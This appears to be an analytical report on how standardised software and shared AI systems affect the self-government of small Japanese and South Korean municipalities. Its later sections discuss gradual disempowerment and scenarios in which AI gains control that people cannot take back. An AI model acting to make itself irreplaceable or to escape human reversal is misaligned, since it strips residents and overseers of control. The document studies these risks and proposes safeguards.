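When a village entrusts a task to the prefecture, authority and responsibility pass to the prefecture, and the prefecture's standards apply. According to the Jichi Sogo Center, the village assembly then cannot supervise the work even indirectly. Under substitute execution, as in Tenryu, the village keeps its authority, responsibility and standards, and its assembly keeps its oversight. The two arrangements can look identical to residents, because a prefectural engineer might repair the village's water main under either one.

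Sharing staff changes local control least. Hiroshima Prefecture and its municipalities jointly recruit digital specialists, and Ishikawa counts 19, of whom 18 work in municipalities. A specialist on the town's own staff can tell the mayor that a supplier's quote is too high. Other schemes provide much less support. Kumamoto Prefecture pays for three people from local companies to advise its 45 municipalities.

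In joint procurement, several governments buy the same system together. The prefecture may collect their requirements, write the specification, choose the supplier and sign the contract. This spares a small office a lot of work, but the office has less say in what it gets. Chiba Prefecture and eight cities bought their AI for welfare counsellors this way, and the AI cut the time needed to write up each consultation by 22% on average. In July 2026 the internal affairs ministry (総務省) asked whether municipalities could go further and run one system together.

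Outsourcing takes some expertise too. Suzuki Takahiro, a law professor on the Jichi Sogo Center's panel, argued that small waterworks need help from other public bodies partly so that they can supervise their contractors. In one city of about 50,000 people, six general clerks look after the sewers. A company inspects some of the pipes, and the clerks find parts of the technical work hard to understand.

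Contracts also have to cover what happens when a company leaves. Toyama, a city of about 400,000, hired a company to run a nature park under a contract that did not mention early withdrawal. When the company wanted to leave because of losses, a city official suggested how to word the request to meet the conditions for cancellation. The city later sought damages and lost, because the court decided that both sides had agreed to end the contract. A town that relies on a company's AI would need someone who knows to ask for contract terms on getting back its data and settings.

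Merging is the hardest option to reverse. Mergers cut the number of Japanese municipalities from about 3,200 in 1999 to about 1,700 in 2010. If a village of 3,000 joins a city of 57,000, its residents make up 5% of the new electorate, enough for about one seat in an assembly of 20. The village gains engineers and a planning department, but an assembly elected mostly by people outside the village can now close its school.

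Small towns will mostly use AI systems that somebody else controls, because few can build or run their own. AI can still seem the best way for a small town to stay independent, since the town keeps its formal authority and does not need a neighbour's consent.

### Twenty systems and one set of standards

Japanese municipalities used to adapt their software to local habits, and each had to pay for its own alterations whenever national law changed. This expense is the ministry's main argument for standardisation. The pandemic added another argument. In 2020 the government gave every resident 100,000 yen, and payments came late partly because digital systems were weak.

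The internal affairs ministry writes the specifications for eight of the twenty systems that municipalities must standardise under the 2021 law, including the one for property tax. The health ministry writes seven, the Children and Families Agency three, and the education and justice ministries one each. The Digital Agency coordinates them. Municipalities should also try to run the software on the Government Cloud, a set of commercial services that the agency has approved. According to the Digital Agency, the providers in November 2025 were Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle, while Sakura, a Japanese company, was preparing to join.

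The specifications cover what the software does as well as how it stores data. Suppliers must include some functions and may choose whether to offer others. In principle, they are not allowed to add functions that the specifications leave out.

Common data formats make shared AI much cheaper. An AI system that handles address changes has to find the date someone moved. If one town's software stores it as "Reiwa 8.11.4" and another's as "2026-11-04" under a different label, a developer has to build and test a separate connection for each. Three hundred designs would need 300 connections, but one may be enough if every town stores the date the same way. The ministry's study group is counting on this, and its field trials build on the common workflows and data layouts that standardisation has produced. Suppliers still interpret the common data list differently, so some of the extra work remains.

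When municipalities share an AI system, its errors spread further but can also be easier to find, if somebody compares the cases. Suppose the system mishandles one resident in 2,000. Officials in a village of 2,000 would see a single odd case and probably treat it as bad luck. Across 300 such villages there would be 300 cases, and an operator who collected the complaints could spot the pattern.

### Did standardisation save money?

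The government originally wanted municipalities to finish moving by the end of March 2026. The number of systems it expected to miss that deadline rose from 2,989 in January 2025, according to a government paper from that June, to 5,009 in October. By the end of December it was 8,956, or 26% of the total, and suppliers' lack of engineers accounted for 95% of these, according to デジタル庁's *特定移行支援システムの該当見込み（概要）（令和７年12月末時点）* (2026).

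On 11 November 2026 the Digital Agency opened a review of the whole standardisation programme. *自治体システム、移行後の運用経費は1.8倍 デジタル庁検討会が標準化の検証開始* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports from the review's papers that 24,353 systems had moved and 10,013 were late. Large governments have a higher share of late systems than small ones. Itabashi, a Tokyo ward with more than half a million residents, had to postpone testing because the supplier of its resident register was short of staff.

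Standardisation was supposed to cut running costs by at least 30% from their 2018 level. Costs were about 140 billion yen a year before the move, and the agency now estimates that they will reach 250 billion in the 2026 financial year. The increase is about 890 yen per resident (110 billion ÷ 124 million).

The state is covering most of the cost for now. About 40 billion yen comes through its general grant to local governments. A special subsidy pays half of the other 70 billion, and according to an official paper from March 2026, an earlier increase in the general grant should cover the local half. This protects small budgets but leaves municipalities dependent on the state to keep paying for systems they are legally required to use.

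Many towns cannot tell whether a supplier's price is fair, so the Digital Agency offers to check quotes for them. In March 2026, one official told a government working group that seven local governments in the official's area were using the service but had no concrete results yet, according to 内閣官房's *国・地方デジタル共通基盤推進連絡協議会ワーキングチーム（第10回）議事要旨* (2026).

Standardisation was also meant to help municipalities change suppliers. Of the 1,658 local governments in the agency's analysis, 826 (50%) kept the same main supplier and only 96 (6%) switched to another. The agency concluded that the tight deadline had prevented real competition. A supplier with too few engineers for its existing customers is unlikely to look for new ones, so common formats may still make switching easier, and the next round of replacements will be a better test.

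In a survey of 62 municipalities in Tokyo, 69% reported more work for staff after changing systems, partly because staff now had to do by hand what the old software had done automatically. About a third thought services had become worse, and under 2% thought they had improved. Some residents complained about the small print on tax notices, which also had character limits that left no room for a detailed explanation. Many of the municipalities had only just changed systems, so some of these problems may be temporary.

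### Gennai, the state's own AI

The Digital Agency runs Gennai, a set of more than 40 generative AI applications that national officials use for tasks such as searching the law, translating, and transcribing meetings. About 180,000 officials have had access since May 2026, in a trial that should lead to full use in the 2027 financial year. In October the agency added tools for AI agents and published safety standards for Gennai, according to its *Government AI GENAI*.

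A major earthquake struck Kumamoto Prefecture on the afternoon of 28 July 2026, and by about 11 a.m. the next day Japan's Digital Agency had opened part of Gennai, its government AI, to the affected municipalities. Other local governments, fire services and volunteer groups could also use it for relief work. The agency's *Government AI GENAI will be urgently provided to local governments* (2026) suggests using it to compare two lists of names, chart the number of evacuees and look up the rules on clearing land whose owner is unknown.

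The emergency service ended on 30 September, except in some damaged municipalities that asked to keep it, where the agency extended it to the end of March 2027. Their requests suggest they found it useful, though the agency's notice includes no figures on use or time saved. The episode also shows that the state can quickly supply AI to a town hall when it owns the platform, and that the state decides when the service stops.

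A planned trial would give municipalities more regular access. The ministry's study group describes a generative AI tool that they could use to search some of Gennai's data. This appears to be what the Cabinet Secretariat (内閣官房) calls the municipal version of "Baibain". The Digital Agency planned to test it on the Government Cloud from about October 2026 to September 2027. It would then decide on a wider release after weighing the results, the total cost and who should pay.

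The plan keeps officials' questions and the tool's answers on encrypted servers in Japan, and rules out using the questions to train Gennai's language models. The agency may still use these logs to improve the service, analyse how people use it and investigate misuse. It could learn which rules confuse officials across the country, which no single town could discover. It would also have a detailed record of what each town hall was working on.

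Cost is another reason to expect more sharing. In November 2026 a fiscal council criticised duplicate investment involving Gennai and noted that government spending on information systems had reached about 1.03 trillion yen in 2024, according to 日本時事新聞's *政府のシステム経費、4年で4割増の1兆300億円 財政審「源内」の重複投資も指摘* (2026).

### A local tax discount in a national system

Suppose that the assembly of an invented mountain town halves the property tax for three years on any empty house whose owner rents it to a family with children. Twelve owners qualify. The assembly has the authority to pass the ordinance, but the discount still has to pass through several systems:

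1. **The tax software.** If the national specification includes a suitable category of reduction, a clerk enters the rate. Otherwise, the supplier cannot simply add one, and the clerk has to keep a separate list and correct twelve bills by hand.
2. **The bill.** The standard form may have no space to explain the discount, so the town encloses a letter.
3. **The chatbot.** In Aichi, where 39 municipalities share one, the prefecture writes the basic answers and each municipality adapts them. If nobody in the town adds the new rule, the chatbot may tell an owner that there is no discount.
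4. **A national AI tool.** It can find the national tax law but not the ordinance, unless someone has loaded it. An agent that checks bills might mark all twelve as errors.

Each of these steps creates work for a small office. If the work becomes too much, the town may drop the discount or never propose another, even though nobody overruled the assembly at any step.

Different people can fix each problem:

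| What needs to change | Who can change it | What the town can do |
|---|---|---|
| The tax system's functions | The ministry, then the supplier | Use the available settings or ask for a revision |
| The chatbot's basic answers | The prefecture | Add a local answer |
| A Gennai application's standing instructions or model | The Digital Agency | Reword its own questions or ask for a change |
| Its own copy of Gennai | The town | Change anything, if it has the skills |

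The arrangement in the last row is possible because the Digital Agency released part of Gennai as open-source software in April 2026, so anyone may copy and alter it. A village with one digital officer could not realistically maintain a copy, but a prefecture could run one for all its municipalities and load their ordinances into it. This would move control from the agency to a government closer to the village.

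Changing the model may also change how "lives with children" is applied, even if nobody has touched the ordinance or the instructions. The town could protect itself by running twenty or so test questions with known answers after each update, but someone would have to tell it about the update.

### South Korea already shares its systems

South Korean municipalities have relied on national software for much longer. Cities, counties and districts use a common administrative system called Saeol for permits, certificates and residents' requests, and a separate national system for welfare. Officials who move to another county find familiar software there, but counties have little choice over their core systems.

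On 26 September 2025 a battery fire at the national data centre in Daejeon disabled 709 government systems, by the later official count. Residents could not order documents through the main government website, and bereaved families had to contact crematoria one by one because the national booking system was down. Local offices were open and fully staffed, but for some services they could only take paper applications and process them later. In November 2023 a network fault had stopped Saeol itself, and neighbourhood offices could not issue certificates.

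Local computers can fail too. The 2011 tsunami destroyed the family registers of four Japanese towns and cities, and officials rebuilt them from copies that the state had kept elsewhere. A county is safest if it shares a system, keeps a copy of essential records at another site, and has staff who can still process an urgent case on paper. A town hall that hands a procedure to AI could lose the ability to do it on paper within a few years, as the people who used to do the work retire.

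South Korea's shared AI platform is similarly centralized. The interior and science ministries set it up, and the counties that use it do not decide which models are available or when one is withdrawn.

Regional mergers could move power in a different way. In July 2024, The Asia Business Daily's *Over 10 Local Governments Pushing Forward* reported that more than ten regions were discussing changes to their boundaries or structure. Daegu and North Gyeongsang Province aimed to form one government by 1 July 2026, and Busan and South Gyeongsang had revived a similar plan. These plans concern provinces and metropolitan cities, the tier above the municipality. A rural county would have to deal with a larger and more powerful regional government after such a merger, though the merger would not by itself abolish the county.

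The island of Jeju abolished its four municipalities in 2006 and put everything under one provincial government. By 2024, after complaints that this had weakened grassroots democracy, Jeju was planning to restore the lower tier of government with three new municipalities.

### Do shared systems keep small towns independent?

Critics of the 2018 plan to run town halls with half the staff predicted that shared systems would leave municipalities carrying out decisions made elsewhere. Much of what has happened in Japan fits that prediction. Ministries define what the software may do, the state sets the deadline and pays most of the extra cost, and few municipalities have changed suppliers.

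A small town with its own system often still depended on its supplier. If only one company understood the town's customised software, the town had to accept that company's prices and wait for its engineers. The government argued in 2025 that municipalities and suppliers no longer had the people or money to maintain separate systems, keep them secure and prepare them for disasters. If the alternative is merging or handing the work to the prefecture, a shared system may let a village keep its own assembly and budget.

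How much a town gives up also depends on the task. The child allowance follows national rules, so a town loses almost no self-government by using the same software as other towns. But towns have a real choice over discounts on local taxes and the points used to allocate nursery places. A standard system protects local control fairly well if it leaves those settings open. If it fixes them, it takes away a choice that the law still gives to the assembly.

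Suppliers may be harder to control than ministries, since voters cannot remove them. Some already serve many governments. Hitachi Systems reports, in a sponsored article, that it moved 477 local governments to the standard systems on time, more than a quarter of the total. ExaWizards (2026) counts 25 of Japan's 47 prefectures among the users of its generative AI service. The standard systems are harder to replace than such AI tools. A town can replace a tool for drafting speeches in a few weeks, but replacing the tax system takes years of preparation. Suppliers would gain much more influence if towns bought AI agents that worked only with the same company's core system, because changing either one would mean changing both.

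Small towns therefore need influence over the standards as well as the right to use the systems. The Digital Agency's review has 11 members, and the local officials among them come from Osaka Prefecture, Tokyo and the city of Wakayama. The national association of towns and villages attends as an observer. The agency is also surveying about 600 local governments before the review reaches its conclusions. One member expects those around April 2027.

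## Is this a step toward AI holding collective authority?

When a ministry decides what a town's software may do, or a supplier decides when to update it, people still hold the power, even if the town did not elect them. AI would hold collective authority only if it controlled choices a community makes together, such as its rules and its budget, and the community could not take back control. Whether town halls are moving that way depends on what they use AI to do.

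### Five things AI might do

| What AI does | Example | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Carries out tasks | Writes the minutes | Officials no longer do the work, and the results are usable |
| Shapes the options | Picks three bus plans for the mayor to compare | The mayor chooses differently when the shortlist changes |
| Decides cases | Accepts or refuses a benefit claim | Officials approve wrong results that a tester has planted |
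| Sets general rules | Fixes a cut-off for every claim | The cut-off changes who gets the benefit, and no person chose it |
| Holds power people cannot take back | Runs an office nobody else can run | People with the legal right to remove the system try to, and fail |

Evidence of one of these is not evidence of the others. For example, a town could give AI 90% of its paperwork and still make every important decision itself.

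People can easily misjudge who set a rule. If a software company's engineer decides that gifts count as income after six months, a person has set the rule, though without authority. If a model learns the same cut-off from old decisions and nobody knows the cut-off exists, it is fairer to say that AI set the rule. An ordinance that AI drafted falls somewhere in between. One could compare the draft with the text the assembly passed and ask the members to explain the reasons for its provisions.

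Power that people cannot take back is the hardest to recognise, because the law may look the same as before. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe, points out that an organisation can keep its legal authority over a system and physical access to it, but be unable to switch it off because there is no workable alternative. The important test is therefore whether people could reverse the arrangement in practice.

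A town's dependence on AI does not by itself give the AI authority, just as its dependence on water pipes does not give the pipes authority. Dependence on AI is different if the system also makes choices that people would want to change.

### Why a town hall might stop needing its residents

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest argument for concern, and its argument does not require an AI system that wants power. It argues that governments and economies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human work. States have needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks, so they have had to keep enough of them willing to cooperate. The paper suggests that this need may matter more than elections, but it is easy to overlook because no state has ever done without people.

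They cite South Korea as an example. Its authoritarian governments had to invest in education, which helped bring about democracy two generations later. States that live on oil revenue, by contrast, depend less on taxes and can more easily ignore their citizens.

If AI did most of the work and generated most of the tax revenue, governments would have less reason to keep people healthy, educated and content. Elections could continue, but politicians might ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means, so that votes had less and less effect on what governments do.

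A depopulating town already has fewer of the people on whom this argument relies:

- **Officials** can object to a bad instruction. Suppose that each official who sees one has a 10% chance of refusing it or warning an assembly member. In an office of 12, the chance that at least one does so is about 72% (1 − 0.9¹²). In an office of three it is 27%. Software adds to these figures only if somebody has designed it to raise the alarm.
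- **Candidates** who want the mayor's job have a reason to attack a bad plan. If nobody stands against the mayor, a plan that AI drafted may go through without anyone having to defend it.
- **Objectors** may have moved away. The parents who would have fought to keep the school open are often the ones who leave.

The argument about taxes applies less well here. Many small Japanese municipalities already receive more money from the state than from their own taxpayers, yet they still care for their residents. Officials' sense of duty may be enough to ensure this, or the state may require it. A local government can keep serving people who contribute little of its money, at least while it has the support of a national government that needs its citizens.

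Town halls also face a different pressure to use AI than companies do. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep people in charge to lose business to companies that don't. A village has no rival that could take over its register of residents, so it can be slow and survive. But it can't find applicants for clerk jobs, and AI may fill the gap without anyone having decided that it should replace people.

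Expecting AI to take over work could make the shortage worse. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes AI more necessary. A young person who thinks AI will soon assess welfare claims has less reason to train for that work, and a village has less reason to pay for the training. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, describes a similar path that begins with AI writing emails and handling administrative tasks and ends with people lacking the skills to take back command.

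Some politicians want to build government around AI deliberately. The Liberal Democratic Party, which has governed Japan for most of the time since 1955, proposed in May 2026 to redesign procedures, staffing and the allocation of powers on the assumption that AI is always running. 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026) also says that an AI-driven state would not leave everything to AI, and that people must keep final responsibility. These aims can conflict, because an office designed around AI that is always running may have no procedures or trained staff in place if somebody wants to stop it.

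### Rule by algorithm, or by the people who write it?

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), Danaher defines an algocracy as a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit how people take part in decisions. The definition excludes machines seizing power. Danaher argues that a legitimate public decision must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder. Danaher concludes that algorithms threaten the legitimacy of public decisions even if the decisions are good.

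Danaher illustrates this with an Amazon warehouse where software puts each product wherever there is room. The workers know this is done to save space, but they can't find anything unless the software plots a route. A village clerk could end up in the same position with the village's records.

Danaher thinks people must be able to examine and challenge the factors behind a decision. That requires knowing more than a system's general purpose, but not every detail. Published points systems for nursery places largely pass this test, because parents can see what earns a point. A language model that ranked benefit claims would probably fail it.

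Danaher answers the objection that programmers are in charge by arguing that a system can become too complicated even for its makers, and that rule by a small group of experts would also exclude ordinary people. A human reviewer may not help, since the resident would then depend on an expert to explain what the algorithm did.

But Danaher does not want governments to get rid of these systems. They can find tax evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and might treat minorities more fairly than prejudiced officials do. The benefit is probably greatest in an office that has lost its staff, where residents are also least likely to find someone who can explain the result.

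*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) shows how power can move from officials to system designers, following two Dutch government services over several decades. In one of them, student grants, officials at first had wide freedom. They might give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for university. By the early 1980s, officials mostly pressed a button to accept what the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, they only typed in the data from the forms, and later the students entered it themselves.

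Speeding fines changed in a similar way. A police officer used to stop the driver and could let them off with a warning. Under a system introduced in 1990, a camera photographs the number plate and a computer sends the fine. A prosecutor could once reduce the fine if a road sign was missing, but the new law did not allow this.

Bovens and Zouridis call the old arrangement a street-level bureaucracy, the one with officials at screens a screen-level bureaucracy, and the automated one a system-level bureaucracy. The judgement that caseworkers used to exercise passed to the designers and legal staff who turned vague words in the law into instructions for a computer. A court rejected one of their interpretations, the way they had programmed students' travel expenses.

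This history supports the worry about lost local control much better than the worry about AI. People made the rules at every stage, and some of the old freedom allowed unfair decisions. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliamentary review of how software translates the law, hardship clauses for unusual cases, and public access to the decision trees. These safeguards would work on rules that a person wrote but would be harder to apply to rules that a model had learned from data. A later essay, *Automated Discretion* (Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens, 2020), also covers organisations that use data science to decide where to intervene. The Korean researcher Hwang warns of a similar change, in which algorithms supply the criteria and priorities for officials' decisions.

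Bovens and Zouridis limited their claim to large, centralised agencies with masses of routine cases, and thought that many small independent offices would face much less pressure to automate. By that reasoning, Japan's villages should have been among the last places to change. Standard software weakens this protection because, for a software designer, hundreds of town halls that use the same forms and rules are much like one large agency, although each still has its own mayor.

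### Who stands above the village?

The first argument against is that a village has little power. Japan's constitution leaves national law to decide how local government is organised, and municipalities can make rules only within that law. South Korea's constitution does much the same. AI that fully controlled a village office could raise the water charges or close a road, but it could not change the criminal law, command the police or stop parliament from taking its powers away.

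Japan's national government could rewrite the rules on AI in town halls, and it answers mostly to people who live outside the smallest municipalities. Even if all 532 Japanese municipalities with 10,000 or fewer residents had exactly 10,000, they would have 5.3 million people between them, about 4% of the population.

A village that can no longer govern itself can also merge with a neighbour. In Japan, its assembly and the neighbour's must apply, and the prefecture then decides. South Korea's National Assembly can merge or abolish a county by statute after consulting the county's council or residents. A village without staff therefore has an alternative to AI, though merging is not always easy, because a neighbour may not want to take on an old population and leaking pipes.

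The remaining residents keep their votes, and a few votes have more influence in a small place. In Japan, a proposed ordinance on most subjects goes before the assembly if one in fifty voters signs for it, which means seven signatures in a village with 350 voters. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, makes a similar point at the national level. It responds to fears of gradual disempowerment by arguing that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI.

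Kulveit and colleagues accept that people may keep their votes but doubt that voting would still give them any control. Formal authority can outlast effective control. Britain's tax office, for example, still collects money in the name of the king, who has no say over the rates. But British monarchs lost that power to other people who wanted it, after a civil war and the execution of Charles I. The software that prints a village's tax bills does not seek power, so the British example doesn't show that AI would gain the control that voters lost.

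Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the 2025 paper treats people as passive. In the paper's scenario, each loss of influence leads to another, but new technology has also provoked resistance, from the Luddites who broke machines in the 1810s to the Hollywood writers who went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička also expects countries to follow different paths. Japan and South Korea already have different rules on automated decisions.

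This criticism is more convincing for a country than for a village. Resistance needs people with time, energy and something to lose, and few remain in a village where most residents are over 70. A strike has little force if the jobs are vacant. Jedlička's account of lock-in even supports the other side. A choice, good or bad, can become hard to reverse because everyone has built on it. Britain set a standard railway gauge by law in 1846, and a standard for municipal software could last in the same way.

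*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, an online reply, questions whether handing decisions to AI is bad. It argues that people are selfish and often incompetent, and that they might have more effective control through AI that reliably did what they wanted. It also asks why people could not deal with problems as they arise. Its guess is that the risks in the 2025 paper are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals.

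That is a reasonable point about a village without an engineer. If residents can use AI to predict which bridge will fail first, they can spend their money on that one and have more control over what happens to them. But this depends on the system working as intended and on somebody noticing if it does not. The village also needs people who still know how to deal with problems as they arise.

A more abstract dispute is whether law could still protect people from much more capable AI once they had lost their leverage over it. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that contracts and property rights would hold only while the AI gained more from cooperating than from breaking them. Today's municipal software doesn't bargain with anyone. If it did, the courts, the ministry that pays for it and the companies that own the computers would hold most of the leverage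 over it, so the law could still protect an emptied village that had no leverage of its own.

### A village with three officials

Imagine a Japanese village with 400 residents, 350 of them voters. It has a village head, an assembly of six and 12 officials. Over ten years nine of the officials retire and nobody replaces them. An AI system takes over the register, the tax bills, most benefit claims and the drafting of plans. The remaining three visit residents, answer the phone and approve what the system produces.

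| | With 12 officials | With three officials and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change a rule? | The assembly, and a clerk applies it | The assembly, but the supplier may have to change a setting |
| Who can overturn a decision? | The head, after an appeal, or a court | The same, though the reviewer may have to come from outside |
| Who can replace the system? | The village | The village in law, probably with the prefecture's help |
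| Who can run the office without it? | The 12 officials | Nobody in the village for long |

The village clears snow for people aged 75 or over who live alone. Ms Hara is 72 and has a broken hip. In December the assembly lowers the age to 70. If the village has 12 officials, a clerk adds her to the list that afternoon. If it has three, the age is a software setting that only the supplier can change, and the next update is in April, so the assembly's decision has no effect that winter.

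The delay comes from the contract, not from AI as such, because a better contract would let the clerk change the age. Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much democratic procedures still affect outcomes. In this village, that could mean counting the days between the assembly's vote and the first cleared path.

Residents still have the right to a human decision, but using it takes more effort. An official can still phone the snowplough driver and send the plough to Ms Hara's house, but a refused benefit is harder to overturn. The head would decide the appeal, but Japanese law normally requires a reviewer who took no part in the original decision. All three officials may have handled the case and, if so, the village would have to borrow a reviewer. Ms Hara could also go to court, if she knows that the decision was wrong and can face a lawsuit.

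The village can leave its AI supplier when the contract expires. Standard data formats should make switching easier, provided that somebody can compare the offers and check that the records have arrived intact, which the prefecture could do. But the village would almost certainly switch to another AI system, because giving up AI would be harder than changing suppliers.

If each official works about 1,900 hours a year, the village office has gone from 22,800 staff hours with 12 officials to 5,700 with three. This estimate assumes the amount of work has not changed, since national law still gives the village the same duties. When the AI system fails, the three officials can do a quarter of the work by hand, if they drop everything else and still know how.

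Registering deaths and helping someone who has run out of food can't wait, but most tax bills can. The village can manage for a few weeks if urgent work takes up 20% of the total, but at 40% some of it will go undone from the first day. Nobody can tell which case applies without trying. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* recommends independent backup systems, people who keep the necessary skills, and rehearsals of the switch. A village could shut down the system for one day every three months and see what the officials can't do.

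On these answers, residents have lost a good deal of effective control, but most of it has gone to the supplier and the prefecture, much as happens when towns share systems. AI may decide many cases in practice if the three officials approve whatever it produces, and earlier experience with human checking gives some reason to expect that they will. But people set the age limit for snow clearing and can still change it.

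South Korea has no close equivalent of this village, because a rural township office there has no assembly of its own. A county could replace almost everyone in such an office with AI without emptying an elected government.

### From one village to a country

Some writers expect AI to replace humans as the main decision-makers, and a few would welcome that. Connecting that idea to these municipalities is an inference, because Kulveit and colleagues write about whole economies and states, Danaher about public decisions in general, and Bovens and Zouridis about large Dutch agencies.

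A village can rely on AI and remain under human control because people outside it can step in. The prefecture can lend an engineer, a court can cancel a decision, and parliament can change the law. For AI to hold authority that people could not take back, those institutions would also have to become dependent on it and lose the people who could judge its work. A shortage of village clerks does not cause that, though the same habit of leaving posts empty once AI can do the job could lead to both.

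The number of villages using the system matters as well. If one office fails, its neighbours can send staff who know how to register a birth or assess a claim by hand. But staff in the neighbouring offices may also have forgotten how if 500 offices have used the same system for 20 years. Merging two of those offices would then produce a larger one that still could not run without the system.
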